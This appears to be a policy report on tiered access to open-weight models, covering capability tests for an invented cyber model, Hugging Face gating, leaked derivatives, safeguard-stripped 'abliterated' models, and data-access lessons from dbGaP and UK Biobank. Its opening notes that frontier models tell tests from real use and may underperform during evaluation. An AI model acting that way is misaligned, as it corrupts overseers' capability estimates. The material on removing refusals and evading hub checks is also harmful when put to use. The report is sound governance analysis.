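Concordia AI and Z.AI warn that frontier models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests. A model that behaves more cautiously during a test will get too low a grade. Finding the answers online will make its grade too high, so Wallace and colleagues blocked websites containing solutions to their hacking exercises. Training the model to succeed at the dangerous tasks may also help, because it is rewarded only for solving them, but this doesn't guarantee that it will show everything it can do.

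Small increases in risk can add up even when the tests are accurate. If a hub published any model that scored no more than five points above the best public one, ten releases could raise the best public score by 50 points. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* finds that developers do not consistently state whether they compare new models with the latest ones or with a fixed baseline, such as the technology available in 2023. Williams and colleagues add that two models with different strengths may be more harmful together than either alone, and comparing the models one at a time would miss this.

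A small difference between models can also obscure how capable they all are. According to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, gpt-oss-120b performed about as well as other leading open-weight models on a test of hands-on biological knowledge, so its release seemed to add little. But the best models on that test, open and closed, were within five points of the estimated level of human experts. A hub should therefore set a limit on a model's absolute capability as well as on how much it adds to what public models can do, and consider what to do when public models have already passed the absolute limit.

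Different tests can point to different tiers. When they cover separate dangers, such as hacking and biology, the strictest result sets the tier. Within one danger, it is better to consider whether the model helps with the step that stops most attackers. A model that answers questions about biological threats better than experts but cannot find the mistake in a failed experiment may not help a novice much, and averaging its scores would obscure this weakness.

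Evaluators also have to specify which attackers they have in mind. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) criticises companies for often leaving this unclear. OpenAI's threshold for biology concerns novices, but the company expects most catastrophic harm from hacking to come from advanced groups. A model that helps expert hackers work faster could therefore belong in a strict tier even if it is useless to beginners.

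### A worked example

Suppose a developer wants to put Terrier, a code model with 120 billion weights, on a hub. Terrier is unusually good at finding flaws in software. The model and all its scores are invented, but this skill is a realistic concern. According to Thinking Machines, Anthropic reported in April 2026 that its Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of unknown flaws, in every major operating system and browser, and had written working exploits, which are programs that take advantage of such flaws.

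The hub's evaluators treat cyberattacks as the main danger and also check for biological risks. They collect 100 flaws that software companies fixed after Terrier's training ended, so the model cannot have memorised them. To pass a task, a model must find the flaw in the unpatched software and write a working exploit.

The hub places each model in a tier using score ranges it has already set and a high estimate of what a skilled attacker could achieve. Models scoring below 20 are public, those from 20 to 29 are click-through, those from 30 to 44 are identity-verified, and those from 45 to 74 are for vetted researchers. At 75 or above, nobody may download the weights. The hub will choose a more open tier than the score indicates only if people can already download a model that does about as well.

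| Model tested | Tasks passed out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Terrier as released | 18 |
| Terrier with its refusals removed | 41 |
| Terrier after further training on exploits, with better tools | 52 |
| Best downloadable model, treated the same way | 30 |
| Best model downloadable two years earlier, treated the same way | 4 |

The first test alone would have put Terrier in the public tier, but the evaluators start from a score of 52 and add a margin. They add ten points because, with only 100 tasks, chance could move the score by about that much in either direction. Terrier also gained five points the last time they doubled their spending on training, so they add another ten for an attacker who doubles it twice more. This brings the high estimate to 72, which is in the vetted-researcher tier.

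They then consider whether existing models make the gate pointless. In late 2026 a real comparison would include GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found that V4-Pro and the older GLM-5.2 matched closed systems from some months earlier. Terrier leads its best invented rival by 22 points, though allowing for chance, the true lead is probably between 9 and 35. That lead is too large to justify a more open tier. The last row of the table shows that public models have gained 26 points in two years, which a comparison with only the latest release would not have shown.

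The four factors support the same decision. Terrier fits on a single server, where nobody else can see what it is doing. If one skilled team published a version without refusals, criminals could use it. Many hospitals and local governments take months to install security updates. In biology, even a fine-tuned Terrier is no better than models that are already public, so its tier depends on its hacking grade.

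The hub lists Terrier in the vetted-researcher tier and expects 50,000 access requests a year. Terrier's score is three points below the level at which the hub would allow no downloads. If the evaluators had allowed for three more doublings of an attacker's spending instead of two, the estimate would have been 77 and no researcher would have received a copy. The test results don't show which allowance is right, so the evaluators should publish their reasoning with the score.

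## Click-through and approval gates on today's hubs

Hugging Face lets developers gate any model they publish there. The gate records who requests the files and can require approval before they download them. However, it covers only the developer's own repository, and anyone who gets access can upload a copy elsewhere.

### How Hugging Face's gate works

Every model on Hugging Face starts out ungated. According to the site's *Gated models*, the developer turns on access requests in the model's settings. Anyone who wants the files must then log in, agree to share their username and email address with the developer, and request access in a browser. After that, their software can download the files with an access token, a string of characters that works like a password.

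In the click-through tier, which is the default, the hub approves every request automatically and the applicant can download the files at once. If the developer chooses manual approval, each request waits on a list until the developer accepts or rejects it. The hub emails the developer about new requests immediately or once a day. When an organisation owns the model, the emails go to its first five administrators. Terrier's 50,000 requests a year would give them about 137 to handle each day. A rejected applicant cannot apply again, but the developer can move the request back to the waiting list.

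Developers can add their own questions to the form using five types of field: a line of text, a checkbox, a date, a country and a list of options. A developer might ask for the applicant's company name and have them tick a box promising non-commercial use. Applicants can't submit a passport or a university letter through these fields, and the form doesn't check whether their answers are true.

Developers who want stricter checks can run them elsewhere and then use a script to tell the hub which usernames to accept. Meta did this when it first released Llama 2, sending applicants to its own website. Other developers use the same hub functions to sell access. An identity-verified or vetted-researcher tier could work the same way, with the hub only admitting users who have already been approved.

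The hub approves individual users, never whole organisations. This gives the developer a person to contact but doesn't show how many people will use the model. For software in everyday use, Hugging Face's *User access tokens* recommends tokens limited to particular models, so one approved employee's token could supply an application that serves a whole company. According to Exoscale's *Deploy gated model*, the cloud provider needs a customer's token only once, to import a gated model, and then runs its own stored copy.

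Organisations on Hugging Face's enterprise plan can also gate a collection of models together. Hugging Face's *Gating Group Collections* says that one approved request opens every model in the collection, including models added later. This saves work when the models are similar, but it could undermine access tiers. If a developer added a much stronger model to the collection next year, anyone approved for a weak model this year would automatically receive it. Developers would need a separate collection for each tier. They also cannot add other people's repositories to a gated collection, so the gate does not cover derivatives that outsiders publish.

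At any time, the developer can download a report listing each applicant's username, name, email address, date of request and status. The developer can also withdraw anyone's access without notice, even after an automatic approval. This stops the person from downloading the files again or getting later versions from that repository. It does not affect files already on their computer, and Exoscale's stored copy would presumably keep running. The developer can email the person and ask them to delete the model, but cannot check whether they did.

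### What different gates stop

Amazon gates models differently on SageMaker JumpStart, its model catalogue for cloud customers. A user who accepts a gated model's licence can run and fine-tune the model. Amazon's *Restrict access to JumpStart gated models* describes how an administrator at the customer's company can then block staff from fine-tuning gated models or limit them to a smaller catalogue of chosen models.

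Amazon's control on fine-tuning lets a customer restrict its own staff but gives the model's developer no say. A hospital could use the setting to stop staff from weakening a model's safeguards by mistake, but a customer who wanted to misuse the model would leave it off. The setting also applies only to training on Amazon's service.

| Gate | Who gets through | Who is stopped | What remains possible |
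|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, automatic approval | Anyone who logs in and agrees to the terms | People unwilling to open an account or share an email address | Using false details; passing on the files |
| Hugging Face, manual approval | Anyone the developer accepts | People the developer rejects, unless they return under another account | Lying on the form; getting the files from someone who was accepted |
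| Amazon SageMaker JumpStart | Anyone who accepts the licence, within limits set by their own company | Staff whose administrator has restricted them | Misuse by a customer that sets no restrictions |

Manual approval can exclude people, but how well it does so depends on what the reviewer knows about each applicant. A university email address is some evidence that the applicant works or studies there. A reviewer who sees only a free webmail address and a sentence about "research" can do little more than guess.

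### How common gates are, and how long people wait

The best figures on gating come from *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), by Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, some of whom work for Hugging Face. The paper covers 2,875 of the site's most downloaded models, which accounted for about half of all downloads between June 2020 and August 2025. Up to 2022, almost none of the downloads were of gated models. In 2025, 2.4% were of models that required users to accept conditions, and another 1.2% were of models that also required them to share information.

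Gating is therefore still rare, and it has not grown steadily. Models that only required users to accept conditions had a higher share of downloads in 2024, at 3.3%. Download shares do not show how many of the hub's 3 million models have a gate, and they probably understate how many important models are gated, since a gate puts some people off downloading.

No published study appears to measure how often developers approve access requests or how long applicants wait, which makes it hard to plan a larger scheme. Hugging Face records when each request arrives and whether the developer accepted it, so it could probably publish useful figures without identifying anyone.

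The available accounts are anecdotal and inconsistent. Intel's *How to Enable Hugging Face* tells readers to expect approval for a Llama 2 model within one working day. In the forum thread *Gated Repo Permission Still Pending*, a user had been waiting "a while" for several newer Llama models. The user who started the thread *Unable to access Llama 3.3 despite attaining it through Llama.com* had obtained the model from Meta's site but was refused it on Hugging Face. Another user replied that Meta's staff make these decisions and that Hugging Face does not normally intervene. In *Request for Manual Review / Reset of Rejected SAM 3 Access*, an independent researcher who wanted to use a Meta image model to label pictures of industrial materials asked the company to reconsider a rejection.

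*When Models Meet Users* (2026), a study of discussions on Hugging Face, found 85 about permission to use a model and only five about licence terms. People rarely post when their request goes smoothly, so the discussions don't show how long applicants typically wait. They do suggest that honest applicants can be refused without explanation and have no clear way to appeal, even for models that are not especially dangerous.

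### How copies escape the gate

Someone in the thread about pending requests suggested using an ungated copy of the Llama model, such as those uploaded by Unsloth, which makes tools for fine-tuning. A person whose request Meta has accepted can make such a copy by downloading the files, perhaps compressing them to run on a smaller machine, and uploading the result to a new repository. The hub treats the copy as a new model, so the copy has no gate unless the uploader adds one, and Meta does not control its settings.

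Longpre and colleagues found that three groups that mainly convert other developers' models into more convenient formats accounted for over 22% of recent downloads. A compressed version of Llama 3.2 1B was among the ten most downloaded models created in the year to August 2025. Most of this conversion work is harmless, and it lets people run models on ordinary computers, so a hub that banned it would lose much of its value.

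*Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) notes that the restrictions in licences such as Llama's generally apply to derivatives, but people often drop them. *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025) traced licences across 1.6 million models and 140,000 software projects. In 35.5% of the steps from a model to an application, the application's developers removed restrictive terms by choosing a more permissive licence. *Don't Trust the Label* (2026) found that licences written specifically for machine learning, some of which forbid uses such as surveillance, survived only 4.2% of these steps.

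Both studies measured how people labelled software, so they do not give a failure rate for gates. They are still a reason to avoid any scheme that relies on each new uploader to copy the conditions by hand. Software could do some of this work. Jewitt and colleagues built a prototype that encodes almost 200 licence clauses and can resolve 86.4% of the licence conflicts in applications.

A gate can also conflict with the model's licence. Hugging Face's example of how to block users in the European Union combines a gate with the MIT licence, which allows redistribution, so an approved user could legally publish an ungated copy. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) argues that standard open-source licences are incompatible with restrictions on use. A restricted tier therefore needs a licence that forbids redistribution, as Carter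 and Butchello propose for the riskier biological tools.

### Models with their safeguards removed

Some derivatives are more dangerous in practice than the originals. In July 2026, Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models with tags indicating that their safeguards had been removed, according to *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), an article for the news site Transformer. The tags were "uncensored", "heretic" and "abliterated", which refers to the refusal ablation that evaluators also use. WNYC's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* puts the number of abliterated models at over 6,000, compared with about 600 in 2024.

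Hugging Face's content policy prohibits models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. The word "designed" makes the rule hard to apply to an abliterated model, which will help with a burglary, a novel or a security audit. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who developed the Heretic tool for removing safeguards, told Stokel-Walker that it simply "turns a model into an answering machine".

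In early October, Hugging Face took down an abliterated version of GLM-5.3 whose name advertised it for offensive cyber operations. Another from the same uploader stayed on the site behind a click-through gate, as did models that other people openly marketed for attacks. The company did not answer Stokel-Walker's questions about why it had removed only one. If the name was the reason, uploaders can avoid removal by choosing a less explicit one.

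A tier based on capability would treat both versions alike, since they started from the same weights. Stokel-Walker reports that Anthropic found GLM-5.3 wrote working exploits for known browser flaws in 12% of attempts. Alan Woodward, a security expert at the University of Surrey, accepts that determined criminals could remove the safeguards themselves, but sees a difference between that and offering everyone a model with the safeguards already removed.

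There is also a case for leaving many of these models up, because researchers use models without refusals to measure what an attacker could do. GitHub, the main site for sharing software code, faces a similar problem with hacking tools. Its policy, *Active Malware or Exploits*, permits material with both defensive and harmful uses on the grounds that it benefits the security community, and restricts it only in rare cases of widespread abuse. Andrew Arditi, one of the researchers whose work led to abliteration, told Stokel-Walker that he felt "a bit torn" about it.

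Hugging Face has the power to act more often. According to ConductAtlas' analysis of its rules, *Hugging Face Content Policy*, the company can remove content and suspend accounts, and users can email a complaint about a decision. When users flag a model as high risk, Hugging Face also considers making it less visible, asking the uploader to make it private, gating it or disabling access. Gating a flagged model is the closest the hub comes to assigning a tier itself.

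However, the process begins after publication and relies on someone noticing the model. In *Announcing our new Community Policy* (2023), the company said it preferred uploaders and users to resolve conflicts together and would intervene only when necessary. That is sensible for an argument about a misleading model card, but it would be far too slow for a restricted model, which people can copy within minutes of its upload.

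### What it would take to cover derivatives

A hub would first have to define a derivative. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient* points out that the term could cover fine-tuned models, a model's outputs, new models trained on those outputs, and systems that use the model as one component. One workable rule would be to start any model containing a restricted model's weights, changed or not, in the restricted model's tier. The uploader could request a more open tier after a new test. A merged model would start in the tier of its most restricted parent. A model trained only on another model's outputs has its own weights, so evaluators would have to grade it separately.

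The hub would then have to find the derivatives, and the simplest method is to ask uploaders to name the parent model. Hugging Face lets them do this in a tag called base_model, which *The ATOM Report* (2026) uses to trace the descendants of popular models. The tag works when uploaders are honest and careful, but anyone trying to evade a tier would leave it blank. Longpre and colleagues hired trained annotators to record where models came from, partly because the hub's own records often lacked such details.

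File hashes can identify exact copies. A hash is a short code calculated from a file's contents, and identical files always have the same one. The hub could keep a list of the hashes of restricted files and block any upload that matches. This check is quick, takes little computation and almost never blocks the wrong file. But changing a single weight or converting the file to another format produces a different hash, so the check would miss nearly all the compressed and fine-tuned versions that people share.

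To find those, the hub would have to compare the weights themselves. Fine-tuning usually changes each weight only slightly, so a fine-tuned copy stays much closer to its parent than to an unrelated model. Compression rounds the weights but leaves their overall pattern. The hub could first rule out models with a different number or arrangement of layers, then compare a sample of weights from the rest.

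The amount of work depends on how many models are restricted. Checking all 3.27 million public models against one another would take more than 5 trillion comparisons, but checking them against 20 restricted models would take about 65 million, plus 20 for each new upload. Scanning the whole site for a particular problem is already possible: *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) reports that a security researcher checked every public model repository for hidden malicious software in November 2026. Comparing weights would take more computing than that search, but a company that stores all the files is well placed to do it.

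Similarity checks would block some harmless models and miss some copies of Terrier. If Terrier's developer had built it by fine-tuning a public model, every other model built from that one would resemble Terrier, and the hub might block thousands of harmless ones. To avoid this, the hub would have to look for the changes specific to Terrier and have a person review close cases. An uploader could get a copy past a simple comparison by reordering the units inside the network, which wouldn't change its answers. Encrypting the files would defeat any comparison, so the hub might have to refuse large files it cannot read.

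Detecting malicious models quickly matters as much as detecting them accurately. Faisal reports 2,428 downloads of the five malicious models before Hugging Face disabled them. Hugging Face should therefore hold suspicious uploads until it has checked them, though this would delay some honest developers.

### Other hubs and torrent archives

Even a perfect check on one hub would not stop people from downloading the same model from another. Faisal found that a copy of one malicious model was still available on Ollama, another service for downloading models, after Hugging Face had disabled the originals. Users can also move models between hubs deliberately. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reports that after Civitai, a hub for image models, announced that it would ban models depicting real people, its users organised on Discord, downloaded the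 models and uploaded them to Hugging Face.

Hubs could limit this by sharing the hashes, similarity fingerprints and tiers of restricted models. They would need to agree on how quickly to act on a match and who would hear appeals. The fingerprints would have to reveal as little as possible about the weights. Hubs might agree most easily on a handful of models that every large hub considers dangerous. Agreeing on thousands of uncensored chatbots would be much harder, because a hub that stayed out could attract the users whom the others turned away.

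BitTorrent archives such as Pirate Face and LibreAGI pose a different problem, because their users download a model in pieces from one another and go on sharing it afterwards. Pirate Face's *Turn AI into torrents that live forever* advertises more than 669,000 eligible models from Hugging Face. Pirate Face publishes the original hash of each file so that people can confirm nobody has altered it. The same hashes would help a hub block exact copies.

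The archive is less durable than its title suggests. Most of the trending models on its home page have fewer than ten people sharing them, and one 765-gigabyte DeepSeek model has just one. While Hugging Face still hosts a model, the archive can also use the hub's copy. If the hub removed that DeepSeek model and the one person sharing it switched off their computer, nobody else could download it until someone with a complete copy shared it again.

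Pirate Face accepts only models that are under the Apache or MIT licence, which allow redistribution, and that are already on Hugging Face. That excludes models under Llama's licence, but other archives need not follow the same rules, and Pirate Face plans to let people publish models directly. Adding a gate to a model that was once public under a permissive licence will mostly inconvenience people who don't know about the archives. A model restricted since its first release is better protected, because an archive can offer it only if an approved holder leaks the files.

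## How genomics and official statistics control access to sensitive data

Model hubs have little experience deciding who may have a file and keeping it from everyone else. Genetic databases and statistical offices have done both for decades, and some have published what the work costs and how often it fails. But they protect records about people, so only some of their methods suit model weights.

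### dbGaP: downloads for approved projects

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much of the country's medical research, runs dbGaP, a database of genetic and health data from many studies. The people in those studies often agreed to only some uses of their data, such as research on one disease. NIH (2026) describes how a scientist gets a copy:

1. The lead scientist fills in a data access request, which lists the datasets, the planned research, any collaborators and the institution's IT director. The scientist also promises to follow NIH's security standard.
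2. A signing official, who can make legal commitments for the institution, reviews the request and co-signs it.
3. A data access committee of government employees decides whether to grant access, checking that the project fits the limits on how researchers may use the data.
4. The scientist downloads the data under a use agreement, which forbids selling it, passing it on or trying to identify anyone.
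5. After a year, the scientist either renews the access or closes the project. Closing it means deleting the data, and the signing official has to verify the deletion.

NIH receives about 4,430 requests a year from 1,123 lead scientists. It estimates that a new request takes the scientist 45 minutes and the signing official 30, while a renewal takes the scientist 15 minutes and the official 18. Half an hour is too short for the official to investigate much, so the signature matters mainly because it makes the institution answerable for what its staff do.

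The system costs NIH $7.5 million a year and employs 25 people. That is about $1,700 per request, although the budget also pays for registering new studies. NIH itemises only technical jobs, so the figure probably leaves out the time committee members spend on reviews. Terrier's 50,000 expected requests would be about 11 times what dbGaP receives.

Waiting times vary by committee. In a complaint included in NIH's *dbGaP Public Comments Data Submission Access Management*, a researcher wrote that several committees took one to three working days, while the National Cancer Institute's took two months, against a target of 21 working days. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke et al., 2026) reports that scientists have found some decisions arbitrary and that appealing is difficult or impossible. Genetic data stays useful for decades, so a two-month wait may be tolerable.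 The same wait would be much worse for a restricted model only a few months ahead of the public ones.

dbGaP's safety record looks good at first. NIH's *Categories, Statistics, and Summary Information on Policy Violations* counts 38 violations among the 42,292 requests that the committees had approved by July 2018, or about 0.1%. The individual cases are in NIH's *Summary of Database of Genotype and Phenotype (dbGaP) Policy Compliance Violations* (2018). At least ten began with mistakes by NIH or its committees, including a software bug that recorded a refusal as an approval. In seven others, scientists did research outside their approved project, and NIH suspended their access for three or six months.

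The cases most relevant to model weights are those in which an approved user exposed data to outsiders. There were at least three, or about one known exposure for every 14,000 approvals. One scientist uploaded data to a file-sharing site, where three unapproved people downloaded it. Another posted data on a public website, and a third gave data to a journal that wanted it for peer review. The true rate could be much higher, because NIH relies partly on scientists to report their own violations. They must do so within 24 hours, but someone who had sold the data would be unlikely to make such a report.

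NIH has also had to recall a dataset that 49 approved users had already downloaded, because it turned out to include data from a person who had withdrawn from the study. NIH asked all 49 users to destroy their copies and any resulting analyses, and confirmed that they had.

### Official statistics: access without a copy

Statistical offices hold tax records, census forms and company accounts, which are too sensitive to hand out even to careful researchers. Many of these offices organise access around the Five Safes, a framework that grew out of work at the UK's Office for National Statistics (ONS) in 2003. It divides the decision into five questions:

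- **Safe projects:** is this a proper use of the data?
- **Safe people:** will these researchers handle it responsibly?
- **Safe data:** how much could the records reveal about a person?
- **Safe settings:** does the place where they work prevent misuse?
- **Safe outputs:** could the results expose anyone?

An office can be lenient on one question if it is strict on the others. Researchers can see detailed records in a secure enclave because the office controls the computers and checks the results. A table anyone can download from the office's website has to be safe without those controls.

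In the UK, the Digital Economy Act 2017 lets accredited researchers work on records with the identifying details removed. To be accredited, applicants need suitable qualifications or experience, and must take confidentiality training and sign a declaration. A panel approves each project separately. The researchers work in an enclave, and staff inspect their results before the results leave it. Under the Act, unlawful disclosure can lead to two years in prison.

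The Census Bureau and other US agencies run the Federal Statistical Research Data Centers with universities and other research institutions. To get access, a researcher needs an approved project and a background check, and anyone using the Census Bureau's confidential data swears to protect it for life. Breaking that oath can lead to up to five years in prison and a fine of up to $250,000. A model hub can write strict terms into a contract, but it can't make breaking them punishable by prison without legislation.

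Checkers have to look for more than names, because results without names can still reveal facts about individuals. Suppose one table shows that 12 people in a village have a certain disease, and another, which leaves out people over 90, shows 11. If only one villager is over 90, anyone can work out that person's diagnosis by subtracting. A checker might round both numbers or withhold them. Such checks are practical because a table of results is usually short and the checker knows what to look for. But they take a lot of work when thousands of researchers produce results every month, as UK Biobank found.

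### UK Biobank's move from downloads to an enclave

UK Biobank stores health and genetic data on 500,000 British volunteers. *Protecting health data at UK Biobank* (Rocher and Morley, 2026) reports that more than 22,000 researchers in 60 countries have used it. A report by its Oversight Committee, published in June (UK Biobank, 2026), explains how UK Biobank checks them. An institution must have a record of legitimate health research and be in a country not under UK, US or EU sanctions. Staff run background checks on individual researchers, who must belong to a recognised research organisation. The institution signs a non-negotiable agreement, reports every year, and sends back its results for others to use.

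From 2012 to 2024, approved researchers could download UK Biobank's data, much as in dbGaP. About 1,500 institutions had permission to do so. They were supposed to delete their copies when their projects ended, but about 700 had not confirmed deletion by June 2026. UK Biobank does not know how many copies remain, though many of these institutions may simply have neglected the paperwork.

Genome sequences take up far more storage than most laboratories have, so in 2021 UK Biobank opened an online platform where researchers could run their software on the data, with £20 million from the charity Wellcome. In 2024 the platform became the normal way to use all the data, and UK Biobank blocked downloads of the original files. But it still let researchers download their results unchecked, so someone could copy participants' records into a new file, call it results and download it.

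Sensitive data has been exposed in both systems. Many scientific journals ask researchers to publish their code, and some researchers uploaded UK Biobank participants' data along with it. In March 2026, The Guardian reported dozens of such cases, which are summarised in Digital Health's *De-identified UK Biobank health data accidentally published online*. One file contained hospital diagnoses for more than 400,000 people. UK Biobank has sent at least 80 legal takedown notices to the code-sharing site GitHub, according to *Protecting health data at UK Biobank*.

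The files contained no names, but a reporter for The Guardian still found one volunteer's hospital records using the volunteer's month and year of birth and the details of a major operation, all of which the volunteer had provided. Collins (2026), UK Biobank's chief executive, replied that the organisation had no evidence of anyone "being unwillingly identified". Rocher and Morley accused it of playing down the exposure.

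UK Biobank now scans code-sharing sites every day and has suspended a major US university because one of its researchers was careless. Since 30 April 2026, its *Policy for use of third-party code-sharing repositories* has required researchers to run their files through a checking tool before posting code on GitHub and to register any public code accounts they hold.

A more serious breach came to light that same month, when an anonymous researcher told UK Biobank on 14 April that someone was selling its data on Xianyu, a Chinese marketplace owned by Alibaba. Staff looked through more than 160 listings and found three that seemed to offer participants' records. In two of these cases, the institution said that someone not registered on the project had used a registered colleague's account. One of these unregistered users was a postgraduate and the other a temporary employee. UK Biobank had vetted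 the account holders but not the people who used their accounts.

UK Biobank believes nobody bought the data, but it has had to rely largely on what the institutions told it. Its own monitoring had missed the listings, and an independent expert concluded that UK Biobank might never have learned of them without the tip.

UK Biobank had more success tracing the data. The participants' code numbers pointed to the project that had received them, so staff could often identify the source from a screenshot. In one listing, however, the screenshot matched a project at a Beijing hospital, but the dataset behind it had gone to a different project in Shanghai. UK Biobank banned the Beijing hospital and its partner while it investigated. Marked copies of model weights could lead to the same difficulty, since a mark shows who received a copy but may not show who passed it on.

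UK Biobank closed the platform on 23 April and notified 28,582 researchers by email. In the summer, Collins (2026) promised in *UKB-RAP* that the platform would reopen in phases from September, at first without any downloads of results. Staff would later check some results by hand, and an automated system would take over in early 2027. Nearly 5,000 people use the platform each month, and UK Biobank estimates that checking all results by hand would take about 80 full-time staff.

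According to UK Biobank's *When will the UKB-RAP re-open?*, the timing of the reopening also depended on outside security experts and the public bodies that supply health records. Caixin's *闲鱼泄露健康数据事件溯源 英国生物银行将加强审查* (2026) reported in mid-November that UK Biobank would reopen in stages, check researchers and institutions more thoroughly, and monitor them more actively. The University of Manchester's *UoM UK Biobank Users Dec meeting* (2026) invites researchers to a briefing on the staged reopening on 16 December, almost eight months after the closure.

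An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre said the most important change was stopping downloads of participants' records, because the old system had depended on trust. A vetted-researcher tier that lets people download weights would also depend on trust. UK Biobank could stop all work on its platform within hours, but a developer cannot stop people from using weights they have already downloaded.

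### Tiers for the data that trains biological models

Bloomfield and colleagues want to apply some of these methods to AI training data. Their Biosecurity Data Levels, which also appeared in Science in February 2026, sort data about viruses by how much it could help a model design a dangerous one. Each higher level adds controls to those of the level below.

| Level | What a model could learn from the data | Who gets access | Main technical controls |
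|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Anything not listed below, which covers most biological data | Anyone | None required |
| 1 | General patterns in viruses that infect animals, plants or fungi | Users under managed access | Access logs, limits on download speed, alerts for unusual activity |
| 2 | How viruses with the potential to cause animal pandemics change hosts, survive outdoors or escape detection | Users with a verified identity | Physical security keys, watermarks |
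| 3 | What makes viruses that infect humans more contagious, more harmful or harder to treat | Users with approval for a particular use | Secure enclave |
| 4 | Which changes make potential pandemic viruses worse than the natural versions | Users who pass screening in advance | Secure enclave with further checks, such as facial recognition |

The proposal rests on evidence that leaving such data out of training makes models worse at tasks involving viruses. ESM3, a protein model, did noticeably worse on tests about viruses when its developers excluded viral proteins from its training. Evo 2, a genome model, did poorly at predicting how mutations affect viruses that infect humans, because its developers had left out the genomes of related viruses. After some of Bloomfield's colleagues fine-tuned Evo 2 on human viruses, it became better at predicting which versions of the COVID-19 virus could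 evade immunity.

The fine-tuning result also explains why restricting data could make it safer to publish weights. If a developer leaves dangerous data out of a model's training, someone who downloads the model can add it back only if they can get the data. Existing data is often easy to get, so Bloomfield and colleagues would restrict only new data. They acknowledge that some models already predict how fit a virus will be from genetic sequences alone. Sequences would mostly be at the scheme's lower levels of restriction, so the scheme would need revising if models can learn the dangerous properties from them.

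Bloomfield and colleagues try to avoid dbGaP's problems in their proposal. An independent Pathogen Data Board would write the rules, so that the agency funding the research would not also police it. Researchers would get a decision by a guaranteed deadline and could appeal to a neutral body. The rules would cover companies as well as scientists with government grants. During a major outbreak, governments would lift the restrictions on data about the virus causing it. However, enclaves with enough computing power to train large models would be expensive to run, and Congress would have to help pay for them.

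*Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026), a blog post by an academic at the University of Virginia, raises a practical doubt about NTI's similar scheme for biological models. Promotion committees took years to start giving scientists credit for publishing code and weights, and most would probably give little credit for a model that few people could download.

### What would work for model weights

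The signing official is probably the most useful feature for a model hub to copy. A hub that approves an individual account has only that person's promise, whereas a university that signs puts its other researchers' access at risk and so has a reason to supervise the laboratory. A signature doesn't guarantee good supervision, since the Chinese hospitals had signed UK Biobank's agreement. A hub should therefore ask who else can use the applicant's computers and accounts, and have the institution register those people.

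Project-based approval would also help, because applicants would have to describe their planned experiments. The reviewer could check that description, which may show that hosted access would be enough. Annual renewal would keep the list of holders up to date and remind people to delete copies they no longer need. The developer could drop the renewals once an equally capable model was public.

A leak of health data can do very different harm from a leak of model weights, though. It mainly harms the people the data describes, and removing their names makes it less damaging. UK Biobank relied on this when it judged the April breach to be contained. Weights have no names to remove, and the nearest equivalent is to filter dangerous material out of the training data. But a model without that knowledge is of little use to a researcher who needs to study that knowledge.

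UK Biobank's volunteers also agreed to take part and can withdraw, and 158 had confirmed their withdrawal by 22 May. A leaked model could harm people who never agreed to the risk and have no contact with the laboratory that lost it. An error rate acceptable for genetic data may therefore be far too high for a model that could contribute to mass deaths.

Output checks work only while the sensitive material stays in the enclave, so they cannot protect weights that a laboratory has downloaded. They also work poorly when the output is itself an AI model. UK Biobank's Oversight Committee warns that a model trained on participants' records might later reproduce them, so someone who takes out only the trained weights could be taking the records too. A statistician cannot check billions of weights the way they would check a table. Bloomfield and colleagues would forbid researchers from taking out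 weights they had trained on the most hazardous data.

Holding someone to an approved project is also harder with a model than with genetic data. Scientists use genetic data mostly for research they intend to publish, so UK Biobank can compare their papers and patents with what it approved. A laboratory with permission to study why Terrier refuses some requests could also use the model to look for flaws in a rival's software. The laboratory would have no reason to publish those results, and the developer would see only the annual report on the approved project.

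## Vetting researchers who ask for weights

A hub with a popular restricted model could receive far more requests than NIH's data access committees do, mostly from people it doesn't know. It could check these applicants in many ways, which take anywhere from seconds to weeks.

### What each check establishes

The table lists the main checks, roughly in order of increasing strength and cost. The last two matter mainly after the hub has approved someone. The times are rough estimates.

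| Check | Work for the hub | What it establishes | How a dishonest applicant gets past it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email domain | Almost none once automated | The applicant can read mail sent to an institution's address | Borrows or steals an account, or keeps one from an old job |
| Identity document | A few minutes, or a fee to a verification company | The applicant's legal name | Uses a forged or borrowed document, or gives a real name that raises no alarm |
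| Proof of affiliation | Several minutes | The applicant has a post at an institution that exists | Forges a letter, or sets up a front organisation |
| Vouching by an institution | Hours per institution, then minutes per applicant | Someone in authority accepts responsibility for the applicant | Finds an official who signs without looking |
| Project review | Half an hour or more of a specialist's time | The stated project makes sense and needs the weights | Describes a believable project and does something else |
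| References and publications | An hour or more | Other researchers know the applicant's work | Has a real career, or friends who will lie |
| Background check | Days or weeks, often with government help | The applicant has no known record of crime or other warning signs | Has never been caught |
| Signed agreement | Minutes per applicant, plus lawyers to write it | The applicant knows the rules, and the developer can sue | Ignores it, perhaps from a country where suing is impractical |
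| Renewal | Part of the earlier work again, usually every year | The holder still has the same post and project | Lies, or keeps a hidden copy after the project ends |

Some of these checks fail together. Someone who steals a scientist's university email account has an institutional address and can answer any message the hub sends there to confirm the scientist's job. A phone call to the department, using the number on its public website, would probably expose the thief. Two checks that rely on different evidence are therefore worth more than three that all go through one email account.

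The checks in the table can deter people who don't want to give their names and make the others easier to trace, but no document shows what a person intends to do. A scientist with a genuine post, good references and a clean record would pass every check, even if they planned to sell the weights.

### Know Your Scientist

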